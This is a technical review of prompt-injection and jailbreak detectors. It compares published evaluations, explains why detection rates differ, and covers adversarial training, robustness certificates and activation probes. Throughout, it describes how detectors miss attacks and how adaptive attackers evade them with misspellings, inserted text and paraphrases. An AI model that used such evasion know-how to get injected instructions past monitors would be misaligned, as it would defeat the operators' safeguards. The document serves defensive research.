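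There is less independent evidence about Azure Prompt Shields, Microsoft's service. None of the three 2026 evaluations compared below includes it, and many researchers prefer open detectors because they can run them on any text and adjust the threshold. Hackett and colleagues (2025) tested it and five other systems, and found ways to evade all six, in some settings completely.

### Why Meta narrowed Prompt Guard

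*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes how Meta rebuilt Prompt Guard. The first version was meant to detect goal hijacking, meaning any attempt to divert an assistant from its task. But a classifier given only the text has no information about the task. An email containing the line "forward this to the accounts team" may be an attack on an assistant asked for a summary, or a normal message that the assistant should act on. The first version raised too many false alarms on such texts.

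Prompt Guard 2 looks only for explicit jailbreak techniques, such as open demands to ignore earlier instructions. These tend to use similar wording from one attack to the next, so a small classifier can learn to recognise them. Meta also made three changes to the training and the input processing:

- It added more varied harmless texts and attacks to the training data, including attacks that its testers had used against earlier versions.
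- It added a term to the training objective that penalises certain overconfident scores, mainly to prevent false alarms on unfamiliar harmless texts.
- It changed the tokenisation so that splitting words or adding spaces would have less effect on the score.

Chennabasappa and colleagues do not report how much each change contributed. They say the new objective leads the model to give high scores to texts that resemble known jailbreaks, even when the texts come from new sources. That would not help with attacks unlike any known jailbreak, which may be why Prompt Guard 2 still scores many of the attacks it misses near zero.

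The larger model, with 86 million parameters, caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on Meta's private English test. The smaller one, with 22 million, caught 88.7%. Meta also machine-translated the test into eight other languages. The larger model's AUC on the translations was 0.995, but the smaller model's was only 0.942, probably because Meta built it on a network without multilingual pre-training. For the translations, Chennabasappa and colleagues don't report recall at a low false-positive rate, the measure that had exposed the first version's weakness in English.

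They also tested the detectors on recorded runs from AgentDojo, in which ten language models had attempted 97 tasks with and without injections. If a detector flagged any message in a run where the attack had succeeded, they counted the attack as prevented. If it flagged a successful run without an attack, they counted the task as failed.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
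| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 stopped 57% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, with almost no drop in completed tasks. Its smaller version stopped 41%. Prompt Guard 2 also did better than the other open detectors tested when each detector's threshold was set to reduce completed tasks by 3%. But all the injections used the same attack format, and Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that Prompt Guard 2 may not be enough against more varied attacks.

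AlignmentCheck, the other defence in the table, is an experimental tool that uses a large language model to check whether an agent's latest action fits the user's request. Meta recommends it for the subtler hijacks that Prompt Guard 2 no longer targets. It is much slower than Prompt Guard 2, and it lowered the task completion rate by more than four percentage points. An operator who installs only Prompt Guard 2 gets a fast filter for explicit attacks, but it will probably miss many politely worded ones.

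### Three evaluations from 2026

Three evaluations from 2026 tested some of the same released detectors on different texts.

Shire and Kim used the 3,918 English prompts in the main test set of PIDS-Bench. More than half are attacks, most of them direct attempts to override instructions, build a false context, assign a persona or extract protected information. The detectors ran at their default settings.

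*When Benchmarks Lie* ran each released detector at one fixed setting on its collection of 18 datasets. The jailbreaks come from two of these datasets, and the indirect injections are mostly instructions hidden in emails, tables and code.

Biswas used direct injections published by the company deepset, a separate set of jailbreaks, and 210 indirect injections from BIPIA. Biswas set the detection thresholds to block 1% of the harmless deepset prompts, so the thresholds were much lower than the defaults.

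Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks missed, followed in brackets by the share of harmless texts blocked.

| Detector | Study | Threshold | Direct | Jailbreaks | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | Shire and Kim | 0.5 | 14.2% (4.6%) | – | – |
| ProtectAI v2 | *When Benchmarks Lie* | Default | – | 26.4% (4.2%) | 92.0% (4.2%) |
| ProtectAI v2 | Biswas | 0.028 | 54.8% (1.0%) | 13.6% (1.3%) | 68.1% (39.7%) |
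| Prompt Guard 2, larger | Shire and Kim | 0.5 | 63.1% (0.1%) | – | – |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | *When Benchmarks Lie* | Fixed | – | 51.5% (0.4%) | 62.7% (0.4%) |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | Biswas | 0.004 | 53.2% (1.0%) | 1.0% (16.6%) | 55.7% (14.5%) |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | Shire and Kim | Default | 58.0% (6.2%) | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | *When Benchmarks Lie* | Verdict only | – | 71.1% (3.0%) | 72.6% (3.0%) |
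| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | *When Benchmarks Lie* | Verdict only | – | 40.0% (4.4%) | 92.9% (4.4%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Biswas | 1% rule | 31.2% (1.0%) | 8.1% (8.8%) | 70.8% (0.1%) |

Shire and Kim do not list false-positive rates on the main test set for the released detectors, but the other figures determine them. If a test has A attacks and a detector catches C of them, the number of false alarms is

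false alarms = 2C / F1 − C − A

ProtectAI v2 caught about 1,776 of 2,070 attacks (85.8%), with an F1 score of 0.9036. That works out to about 85 false alarms among 1,848 harmless prompts (4.6%). The same calculation gives one false alarm for Prompt Guard 2.

Every detector in the table missed more than half of the indirect injections. The lowest miss rate, 55.7%, came with a false-positive rate of 14.5%, which would be too high for most applications. Results on direct attacks and jailbreaks ranged from nearly perfect to poor, even for the same detector.

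### Why one detector gets such different results

ProtectAI v2 caught 85.8% of the attacks in PIDS-Bench but only 8% of the indirect injections in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Both studies used the default threshold, so the threshold cannot explain the difference. The false-positive rates were also nearly the same, although the studies measured them on different harmless texts.

Detection rates vary much more with the kind of attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie* alone, ProtectAI v2 caught 100% of the password-extraction attempts, 73.6% of the jailbreaks, 8% of the indirect injections and none of the plainly harmful requests. An average over these categories therefore depends mostly on their proportions. The detector would catch about 67% of the attacks in a test made up of 90% jailbreaks and 10% indirect injections, but only about 15% if those proportions were reversed.

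The AUC figures support this explanation because they do not depend on a threshold. They show that ProtectAI v2 ranks many kinds of direct attack well but injected documents badly. Its AUC was 0.974 on PIDS-Bench, and in Biswas's tests it was 0.986 on jailbreaks, 0.882 on direct injections, and 0.444 and 0.424 on the two kinds of indirect injection.

Some "misses" depend on what the tester counts as an attack. A plainly worded request for dangerous information contains no injection, so an injection detector that passes it is arguably right. Llama Guard, which Meta designed to detect harmful content, caught nearly all of those requests. Labeling also affects the results on BIPIA, which supplied more than half of the indirect injections in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Biswas removed BIPIA's harmless tasks before testing. If the larger collection in *When Benchmarks Lie* kept them, as seems likely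 from its size, some of its misses are texts that a detector could reasonably pass.

Low thresholds make some results look better and others harder to explain. The clearest case is Prompt Guard 2, which missed 51.5% of jailbreaks in *When Benchmarks Lie* but only 1.0% in Biswas's test. In Biswas's test, it also wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless prompts from the same jailbreak dataset, compared with a false-positive rate of 0.4% in the first study. The two studies used different jailbreaks, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the threshold.

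ProtectAI v2 missed 54.8% of the direct attacks from deepset in Biswas's test, at a threshold of 0.028, but only 14.2% of those in PIDS-Bench, at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold never makes a detector miss more attacks, so the deepset attacks must be harder for it. According to the summary in *When Benchmarks Lie*, they include attempts to introduce political bias as well as attempts to override instructions, and the detector may not classify attempts to introduce bias as attacks. Some of the public prompts in PIDS-Bench may also have been in ProtectAI's training data, which would have made that test easier.

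Shire and Kim found that a threshold of 0.002 gave ProtectAI v2 the best F1 on their validation set. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.002 raised recall on the main test set only from 85.8% to 91.3%, while the share of hard harmless prompts that the detector blocked rose from 21.6% to 32.2%. Most scores evidently lie close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between 0.002 and 0.5 affects few texts.

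False-positive rates vary as much between harmless texts as miss rates do between attacks. Prompt Guard 2 raised one false alarm on the main PIDS-Bench test set, but it blocked 15.2% of the hard harmless prompts and 33.2% of the harmless prompts in unusual formats. ProtectAI v2 blocked 45.3% of the prompts in unusual formats. Biswas found that ProtectAI's detector blocked 46.0% of NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts with trigger words, which is close to the 43.4% that Li and Liu had measured on the same prompts.

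Prompt Guard 2's results also depend heavily on the choice of texts. At a 1% false-positive rate, the larger model caught 97.5% of attacks on Meta's private test but only 46.8% of those in the deepset collection. Both figures can be correct, because Meta's test measures only the detection of jailbreak techniques and the deepset attacks are broader. On Biswas's jailbreaks the model had an AUC of 0.993, which is consistent with Meta's claim. But its F1 was only 0.19 on the PIDS-Bench test set with attacks written in the vocabulary of medicine, law, finance and code. That means it caught between about 10% and 21% of those attacks, depending on how many harmless texts it blocked. Llama Guard 3, which is not a specialised injection detector, reached an F1 of 0.79 on the same texts.

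The way a tester presents text to a detector can also affect the result. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin joined the messages of each conversation into one text before giving it to Prompt Guard 2 or ProtectAI v2. All the password-extraction attempts came with the same developer's message, which told the model to keep a password secret whatever the user tried. Prompt Guard 2, ProtectAI v2 and deepset's detector each caught 100% of these attempts. They may recognise password extraction very well, or they may have reacted to the developer's message, which was part of every text. The collection has no harmless conversations with that message, so the two explanations can't be separated.

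Comparisons within one study can mislead too, if the detectors have different false-positive rates. The activation probe in *When Benchmarks Lie* caught 66.7% of indirect injections at a threshold of 0.5, and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. But the probe also blocked 6.8% of harmless texts, compared with 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold until it also blocked 0.4%, it caught 20.5% of the indirect injections and 20.4% of the jailbreaks, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of the jailbreaks. Fomin writes in the introduction that the probes lead on indirect attacks at matched false-positive rates. This is true against Llama Guard and the language-model judge, at rates of 3.0% and 4.4%, but not against Prompt Guard 2.

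The evaluations therefore do not support a single ranking of the detectors. ProtectAI v2 is a reasonable choice for direct attacks like those in PIDS-Bench, but it performs poorly on documents. Prompt Guard 2 raises few false alarms on ordinary text at its default threshold but misses about half or more of the attacks in most of these tests. An operator would learn more from testing detectors on a few hundred harmless texts from their own application, together with attacks it is likely to face, than from any published average.

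### Whether the missed attacks work

In Biswas's experiment with two protected models, about 41% of the 210 indirect injections worked on Qwen2.5-7B and 43% on Qwen2.5-3B. The models almost never behaved this way on the clean documents, so the injections caused nearly all of the behaviour.

An instruction to use emoji in the answer worked every time on both models, while instructions to encode or translate the answer worked between a third and half the time.

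The next table compares the attacks that each detector missed with those it caught.

| Detector | Model | Missed attacks that worked | Caught attacks that worked | Share of working attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 7B | 38% | 46% | 64% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3B | 43% | 43% | 68% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 7B | 44% | 37% | 60% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 3B | 41% | 45% | 53% |
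| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 7B | 42% | 27% | 97% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 3B | 44% | 18% | 98% |

For ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, missed attacks worked about as often as caught ones. The difference was larger for the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model, but it caught only 11 attacks, so two or three more successes among them would remove most of the difference. Biswas concludes that the detectors do not stop dangerous attacks more reliably than ineffective ones.

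The test is too small to establish that missed and caught attacks succeed at equal rates. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and the 7B language model, the difference is 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The success rate of missed attacks could therefore be somewhat lower than that of caught ones, or up to about 20 points higher. Most attacks in both groups failed, but about two in five of the missed ones worked, so the data rule out the possibility that almost all misses are harmless.

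In this test, an operator could have estimated the share of working attacks that a detector misses from its overall false-negative rate alone. ProtectAI v2 missed 68% of all attacks, and 64% and 68% of those that worked on the two target models. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 56% of all attacks, and 60% and 53% of the working ones.

That may not hold elsewhere. In the AgentDojo runs, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed about 43% of the attacks that had worked, a smaller share than in either of Biswas's tests. The AgentDojo attacks all used one format, which Prompt Guard 2 may detect unusually well.

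The 41% and 43% are weak evidence about current systems. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, both models are very small by 2026 standards, and Biswas ran them compressed to save memory. They only summarised documents, with no tools and no instruction to distrust the content. A newer model trained against injections might obey far fewer of the injected instructions. It might also resist the obvious attacks, which detectors tend to catch, better than the subtle ones, which they tend to miss. Missed attacks would then work more often than caught ones, and the detector would add less protection than its false-negative rate suggests. Settling this would require repeating the test with current models.

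### Fixed tests and adaptive evaluation

All the results in the tables come from attacks that nobody had adapted to the detector under test. The AgentDojo test replayed old recordings, so the attacker could not respond.

Anyone can repeat a fixed test, and developers can use it to check whether a new version of a detector has become worse. Fixed tests are also the natural way to measure false positives, because people who write harmless texts are not trying to trigger the detector. They also give a fairly good estimate of how a detector will handle attackers who copy known attacks unchanged.

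They say much less about an attacker who keeps trying. With the notation from the section on small changes, where s is the score and t the threshold, the two kinds of test measure different quantities:

fixed rate = share of attacks x with s(x) < t

adaptive rate = share of attacks x for which some allowed version x′ has s(x′) < t

An allowed version keeps the meaning of the attack and stays within the tester's budget. The unchanged attack is an allowed version, so the adaptive rate cannot be lower than the fixed rate, but it can be much higher. Testers cannot try every version, so the adaptive rate they measure is a lower limit on the true rate. A low measured rate may only mean that the search was weak, as it did in Biggio and colleagues' first tests of neural networks on PDF files.

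The two kinds of test can rank detectors differently. Suppose detector A misses 5 of 100 attacks in a fixed test and 70 after the attacker adapts them, while detector B misses 15 and then 40. A is better against copied attacks, but a fixed test alone would not show that B is better against a persistent attacker.

According to *When Benchmarks Lie*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and argue that fixed tests overstate robustness.

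Results from adaptive attacks are hard to interpret without the test conditions. The tester has to report whether the attacker could see the detector's weights, its scores or only its verdicts, and how many attempts the attacker had for each attack. The tester should also fix the false-positive rate beforehand, since a detector that blocks nearly everything will resist almost any attacker, and must check that the altered attacks still work on the protected model.

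Adaptive attacks lose much of their value as a test when researchers reuse them. Once a developer has trained a detector on the evasions that testers found, those evasions become a fixed test, and a good score shows only that the detector has learned them. Testers then have to search for new evasions against the retrained detector. The LLMail attacks are also a fixed test for any detector outside the contest that produced them. Biswas left them out because most of them try to make an assistant send data through unauthorised tool calls, and because the collection has no matching harmless emails for measuring the false-positive rate.

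Shared testing software can remove some of the differences that make the 2026 results hard to compare. PIArena, which Geng, Yin and colleagues published in 2026, is a platform for evaluating defences against prompt injection. *When Benchmarks Lie* describes it as unified and extensible, meaning that researchers can run different defences in one system and add to it. If they also used the same harmless texts and the same false-positive rate, a difference between two detectors would be much more likely to come from the detectors themselves. Researchers would still have to judge which attacks an application will face, and the platform's results will go out of date unless people keep adding new attacks and adapting the old ones to each new defence.

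## Training for robustness and proving it

Adversarial training makes the search for new evasions part of training. Certification proves that no change to an input, up to a certain size, can alter the detector's classification.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training adjusts a detector's parameters, θ, to lower its average loss, a number that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each example with the highest loss that an allowed change can cause. If A(x) is the set of allowed versions of a text x, y its label and L the loss, the problem is

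min over θ of E[ max over x′ in A(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The maximum represents the attacker's search, and the minimum represents the developer's response. Suppose an attack has three allowed versions, which the detector scores at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The usual loss for an attack with score p is −ln p, which gives 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61. Adversarial training uses the version with the highest loss, 1.61. A fourth version outside the allowed set could score 0.01 without affecting the training.

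One round of training goes roughly like this:

1. Take a batch of attacks and harmless texts.
2. For each attack, search the allowed versions for the one that the current detector scores lowest.
3. Adjust the parameters to raise the scores of those versions while keeping the scores of the harmless texts low.
4. Start again with the changed detector, which may now have different weaknesses.

The repeated search is the main difference from ordinary data augmentation, where the added examples stay the same while the detector changes.

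If the highest loss across an attack's allowed versions is below ln 2 (about 0.69), every version scores above 0.5, and a detector with that threshold blocks them all. But a search can miss the worst version, so the true maximum may be higher than the one it finds. A low loss on the training attacks also doesn't guarantee a low loss on new attacks or on versions with changes outside the allowed set.

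Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust the search on images, because when they started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the highest losses it found were all similar. Their best networks classified over 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify unaltered images, which is discouraging for small, fast detectors.

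### Results for text classifiers

In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared several kinds of adversarial training on a classifier that sorts news articles by topic. The table gives the share of articles classified correctly with no attack and under three kinds of attack.

| Training | No attack | Synonyms from word embeddings | Synonyms from a language model | Character changes |
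|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94–95% | 15.8% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Slightly shifted embeddings | 95% | 22.3% | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Most damaging synonyms | 92–94% | 23.7% | 39.1% | 49.7% |

Shifting the embeddings helped only a little, perhaps because most of the shifted points don't correspond to real words. Training on word replacements helped more against two of the attacks. On short film reviews, accuracy under the first attack rose from 5.4% to at most 13.9%, and training on damaging synonyms lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by up to six points. The attacks may look stronger than they are, since human judges have found that many such replacements change the meaning.

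Training a model to resist one kind of change often doesn't make it resist another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested models that give texts a score, including some that rank search results. Training against small token changes did not reliably help against inserted queries or sentences, and stronger training sometimes went with less robustness to them. Training on insertions was the clearest way to resist them, but it typically helped less against other changes. A developer who trains a prompt detector only on misspellings therefore has little reason to expect it to resist added text.

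### DataSentinel

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applied min-max training to detecting indirect injections. Its detector builds on known-answer detection, in which a language model receives the text being checked along with an instruction to repeat a secret string and ignore the text. If the string is missing from the answer, the text has probably diverted the model, so the detector flags it. This works best when the detector's model is easy to divert, so the researchers trained theirs to be more easily diverted.

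In each round, a simulated attacker looked for a change that would get an injected instruction past the detector while the protected model still obeyed it. The second requirement rules out changes that garble the instruction. The researchers then trained the detector to repeat the secret string after reading clean texts but not after reading the altered attacks. To save computing time, they searched for one short string to add to all the attacks in a round, which they acknowledge may have weakened the simulated attacker.

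After three rounds, the detector was tested on 35,700 injected texts from nine existing attack methods. It missed no attacks in most combinations of method and task, and at most 7% in any combination. It raised one false alarm on 700 clean texts, which is consistent with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 0.8%.

In a separate adaptive evaluation, the attacker knew everything about the detector except the secret string. The injected instruction always asked for sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). The table gives the share of attacks the detector missed under the strongest of the three adaptive attacks.

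| The application's own task | Known-answer detection, untrained | Trained without a simulated attacker | Min-max training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate sentences | 18% | 43% | 0% |
| Grammar correction | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Hate-speech detection | 34% | 24% | 6% |
| Comparing the meaning of sentences | 27% | 16% | 0% |
| Spam detection | 53% | 28% | 1% |
| Summarisation | 39% | 27% | 4% |
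| Sentiment analysis | 93% | 96% | 87% |

The version without a simulated attacker had 3,000 training steps, compared with 1,500 for the min-max version, so too little training does not explain its misses. But its training examples included only the simplest form of injection, and more varied examples might have closed part of the gap without a simulated attacker.

The last row shows a limit of the method. When the application's task is sentiment analysis, an attacker can alter the review so that the model misclassifies it, without injecting an instruction. A detector that looks for instructions therefore misses the attack.

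Min-max training helped an ordinary classifier built on the same language model much less. Averaged over the seven tasks, the classifier's false-positive rate fell from 72% to 53%, and its miss rate on one attack method fell from 34% to 29%. Much of DataSentinel's advantage must therefore come from the secret string, although these classifiers were trained on a single dataset and were weak baselines.

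The design also depends on the detector using a model that injections can divert. Liu and colleagues tested known-answer detection with the same model as both the detector and the protected model. Other researchers had trained that model to ignore injected instructions. The detector missed 99% of the adapted attacks, but only 5% of those it missed made the protected model complete the injected task.

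Over-defence is a more practical worry, because DataSentinel flags instructions whether or not they are malicious. Its developers warn that it may flag instructions that users include with their own data. The 700 clean texts came from standard language datasets, so the single false alarm is weak evidence of how often the detector would flag emails or tool outputs that contain ordinary requests. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) argues that adversarial training helps such detectors against specific attacks but cannot cover the practically unlimited number of equivalent wordings.

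Training took about three hours on one graphics card, which cost $0.90 to rent. Each check took 1.6 seconds, or 0.7 seconds with a smaller model that performed about as well. Prompt Guard 2 takes less than 0.1 seconds for a full segment, though on different hardware.

### Stronger simulated attackers

*WARD* (2026) describes a detector for web-browsing agents. During training, a simulated attacker could make five attempts per example, adapting to the detector's responses. In the test, the attacker could make ten, on websites the detector had not seen. The detector became more robust with each training cycle.

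Some robustness also carries over to new settings. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), researchers trained a classifier on harmful cybersecurity requests containing injections designed to evade it. The classifier also resisted similar injections in records of AI agents at work, where they appeared in the AI's message instead of the user's. The gain depended somewhat on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each training step changes the model. The injections were similar in both settings, so this result is consistent with the poor transfer between different kinds of change.

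A thorough search takes a lot of compute. *SecPO* (2026), which trains the protected model instead of a detector, tries 240 injections for each training example. A full search for all 19,157 of its examples would take about 4.6 million trials. According to *LocalAlign* (2026), existing defences against prompt injection only partly follow the principle of training on the worst case, and the compute required may be one reason.

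### A certificate from random masking

A certificate is a proven lower bound on the robustness radius, so no search within that bound can find a successful attack. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies text classifiers against attacks that replace words with synonyms. The proof requires the developer to know which synonyms the attacker will use, and Zeng and colleagues object that real attackers can choose their own.

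Random masking avoids this assumption. Levine and Feizi (2019) developed it for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, and Zeng and colleagues adapted it to text. The detector makes many copies of a text with n words, keeping k randomly chosen words in each copy and hiding the rest. A classifier trained on such copies labels each one, and the detector returns the majority label.

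Suppose an attacker replaces d words. If a masked copy keeps none of those words, it looks exactly the same for the original and the altered text, so the classifier must give it the same label both times. There are C(n, k) ways to choose the k words to keep, and C(n−d, k) of them avoid every changed word. Only the remaining copies can change their vote, and their share is

Δ = 1 − C(n−d, k) / C(n, k)

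In the worst case, the change switches all of these copies' votes from "attack" to "harmless". If p is a lower bound on the original share of "attack" votes, the share after the change is at least p − Δ. As long as p − Δ is above 0.5, the verdict is guaranteed to remain "attack".

For a text of 100 words with 10 kept and a lower bound of 0.80, the formula gives these values.

| Words changed | Largest possible shift, Δ | Guaranteed share of "attack" votes |
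|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.191 | 0.609 |
| 3 | 0.273 | 0.527 |
| 4 | 0.348 | 0.452 |

The certificate therefore covers any replacement of up to three words, including misspellings and invisible characters inside those words. Changing four words might flip the majority, but the calculation does not show that any four-word change would evade the detector.

There are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 of 100 words, so the lower bound has to come from a sample. If the detector classifies 81% of 5,000 random copies as attacks, the share among all possible copies is at least about 80%, with 95% confidence. The certificate also holds with 95% confidence, so it is not an absolute guarantee.

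The bound works in both directions, which matters because an operator sees only the altered text. If the detector passes a text and certifies that changing up to three words would not change the verdict, the text cannot be a three-word alteration of an attack that the detector would have blocked. It could still be an attack that the detector would have missed even without the alteration.

A developer can certify more changes by keeping fewer words in each copy. Even if the classifier labels every copy an attack, keeping 10 of 100 words certifies at most six changes. Keeping five raises the maximum to twelve, but the classifier must then recognise an attack from five scattered words. The developer could also have the detector block a text once 30% of its copies are labelled attacks. The text in the table would then be certified against six changed words, but the detector would block more harmless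 texts.

### How much masking a text can bear

Zeng and colleagues measured this tradeoff on news articles and short film reviews. The "words certified" columns show how many changed words the certificate covered for at least half of the test texts.

| Words masked | News, accuracy | News, words certified | Reviews, accuracy | Reviews, words certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
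| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | None |

Many words in a news article indicate its topic, but a review's verdict may depend on only one or two, which heavy masking usually hides. An indirect injection is more like the review. If a 200-word email contains a ten-word instruction and the detector keeps 10% of the words, each masked copy contains one word of the instruction on average, and about a third of the copies contain none. *CluCERT* (2025) replaces masked words with similar ones, which should preserve more of the evidence.

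The certified numbers in the table are also somewhat optimistic. Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor β, the probability that a copy of the original text gets the correct label when it contains at least one of the words the attacker will change. With β = 0.8, the certificate for the 100-word example would cover four changed words instead of three. But they estimate β by averaging over randomly chosen words, whereas an attacker would choose the words that matter most. Levine and Feizi's simpler bound doesn't have this weakness.

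In tests with actual attacks, the masked news classifier kept 55.1% of its verdicts correct under the first word-replacement attack, compared with 15.8% for the ordinary classifier. The figure dropped to 42.7% when the masked classifier averaged its outputs instead of counting votes, evidently because counting votes gives the attacker's search less information. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) likewise found that the measured robustness of random masking came largely from obstructing the attack's search. A better search could therefore erase part of the measured gain, though not the part that a valid certificate covers.

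### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, used a simpler argument against added text. Their procedure, erase-and-check, runs a filter for harmful requests on the whole prompt and on copies with one token removed from the end, two tokens removed, and so on up to a maximum. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If an attacker appends up to that many tokens to a harmful request, one of the copies is the original request, so the procedure is certain to block the altered prompt if the filter recognises the original as harmful.

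The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's ordinary detection rate on unaltered harmful requests. This rate was 92% for Llama 2 on 520 AdvBench requests and 100% for a fine-tuned DistilBERT on 120 AdvBench requests. With up to 20 tokens erased, the procedure passed 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT.

The certificate's guarantee does not apply to altered versions of a request, though, if the filter misses the original. The 100% result also comes from AdvBench, and the DistilBERT filter had trained on other requests from the same collection. Detection can be much worse on a different collection of harmful requests, as Fomin's probes showed.

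Erasing can also turn a harmless prompt into one that looks harmful. Removing the end of "How do I kill a background process?" may leave "How do I kill". Kumar and colleagues reduced such errors by also training DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts. They generated all their safe prompts with ChatGPT and did not test on collections of harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

The number of copies grows quickly when the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the procedure needs 20 shortened copies to cover additions of up to 20 tokens at the end, and 1,810 to cover an unbroken block of up to 20 tokens at any position. Covering six scattered tokens takes more than a billion copies. In experiments with DistilBERT, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens to 28 seconds for six.

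Kumar and colleagues therefore also tried versions that check only some of the copies. One checked 30% of them in under 0.03 seconds per prompt and caught more than 90% of requests with adversarial endings. It has no certificate, because it may skip the copy with exactly the adversarial ending removed.

### What certificates can promise a detector's operator

Masking also takes a lot of computation. Zeng and colleagues classified 1,000 masked copies to reach a certified verdict and another 5,000 to calculate the certificate. If each copy took 19 milliseconds, as a full segment does with the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model, the first 1,000 would take 19 seconds to process one after another. Parallel processing would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

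A developer can avoid some of this computation by certifying a test collection once and using fewer copies in operation. Zeng and colleagues used 100 copies in their tests against actual attacks. But using fewer copies makes close verdicts unreliable. If the true share of "attack" votes is 0.527, as in the example with three changed words, a sample of 100 copies would fail to produce a majority for "attack" about a third of the time. With 1,000 copies, this would happen about 5% of the time.

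A certificate also depends on a correct proof. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses the masking argument against jailbreaks, but its published theorem requires a lead over the runner-up of only 1 − 2C(n−d, k)/C(n, k). Levine and Feizi's proof requires a lead of 2Δ, which is larger by 1. For three changed words in the example above, the published condition requires a lead of −0.45, so it would certify even the narrowest majority, although those changes could flip 27% of the votes.

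Other certificates depend on assumptions that a developer has to check with data. SmoothLLM is a defence that makes random changes to copies of a prompt. One earlier guarantee for it assumed that an adversarial ending always stops working once enough of its characters are changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) more realistically allows a small share of the changed endings to keep working, but the developer has to estimate that share from known attacks, so the guarantee may not hold for new kinds of attack.

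The basic masking certificate covers only replacements. Inserting one word near the start of a text shifts every later word, so a word-by-word comparison may count nearly all of them as changed. *CERT-ED* (2024) solves this by deleting words at random instead of masking them, which extends the certificate to insertions and deletions. It gave better certified results than Zeng and colleagues' method on four of five datasets and resisted actual attacks better in 38 of 50 comparisons. Its advantage was less consistent against attacks that insert or delete text.

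Rewritten attacks are a harder problem because a paraphrase may change most of the words in an instruction, while the certificates for news articles covered changes to about five. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness "does not (yet) imply model security". *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) checks whole regions of a classifier's internal representations instead of counting changed words, since different wordings of the same request might lie close together there. It found gaps in every toxicity classifier it examined. But a region may contain points that no actual text produces, and some harmful wordings may lie outside it.

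Certificates are more useful against small disguises, especially after normalisation. If the detector cleans a text before masking it, only the words that still differ after cleaning count towards d. Even if an attacker put a known look-alike letter in every word, the cleaning would reverse those substitutions and none would count. The certificate would then cover a few misspellings or synonyms that the cleaning does not reverse.

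## Detectors that read internal states, and limits on what a missed attack can do

Cleaning, retraining and certification are all meant to improve how a detector handles the text. A developer can also detect attacks from the protected model's internal states as it processes the text, or accept that some attacks will get through and limit what they can do.

### From hidden state to score

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. To build an activation probe, a developer runs labelled attacks and harmless texts through the model and records the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, often the last token. Call this vector h. The probe has one weight for each number in h and a constant b, and its score is

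p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. If h = (0.5, −1, 2), w = (1.2, 0.4, 0.8) and b = −1, the sum in the exponent is 0.8 and the score is 0.69. If the text is an attack, the score is 0.31 below the target of 1, so training adds a small multiple of 0.31 × h to w and the same multiple of 0.31 to b. With a multiple of 0.1, the score for the same text rises to 0.73. For a harmless text, training moves w and b the other way, and in both cases the language model itself does not change.

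Running a probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model computes its hidden states anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

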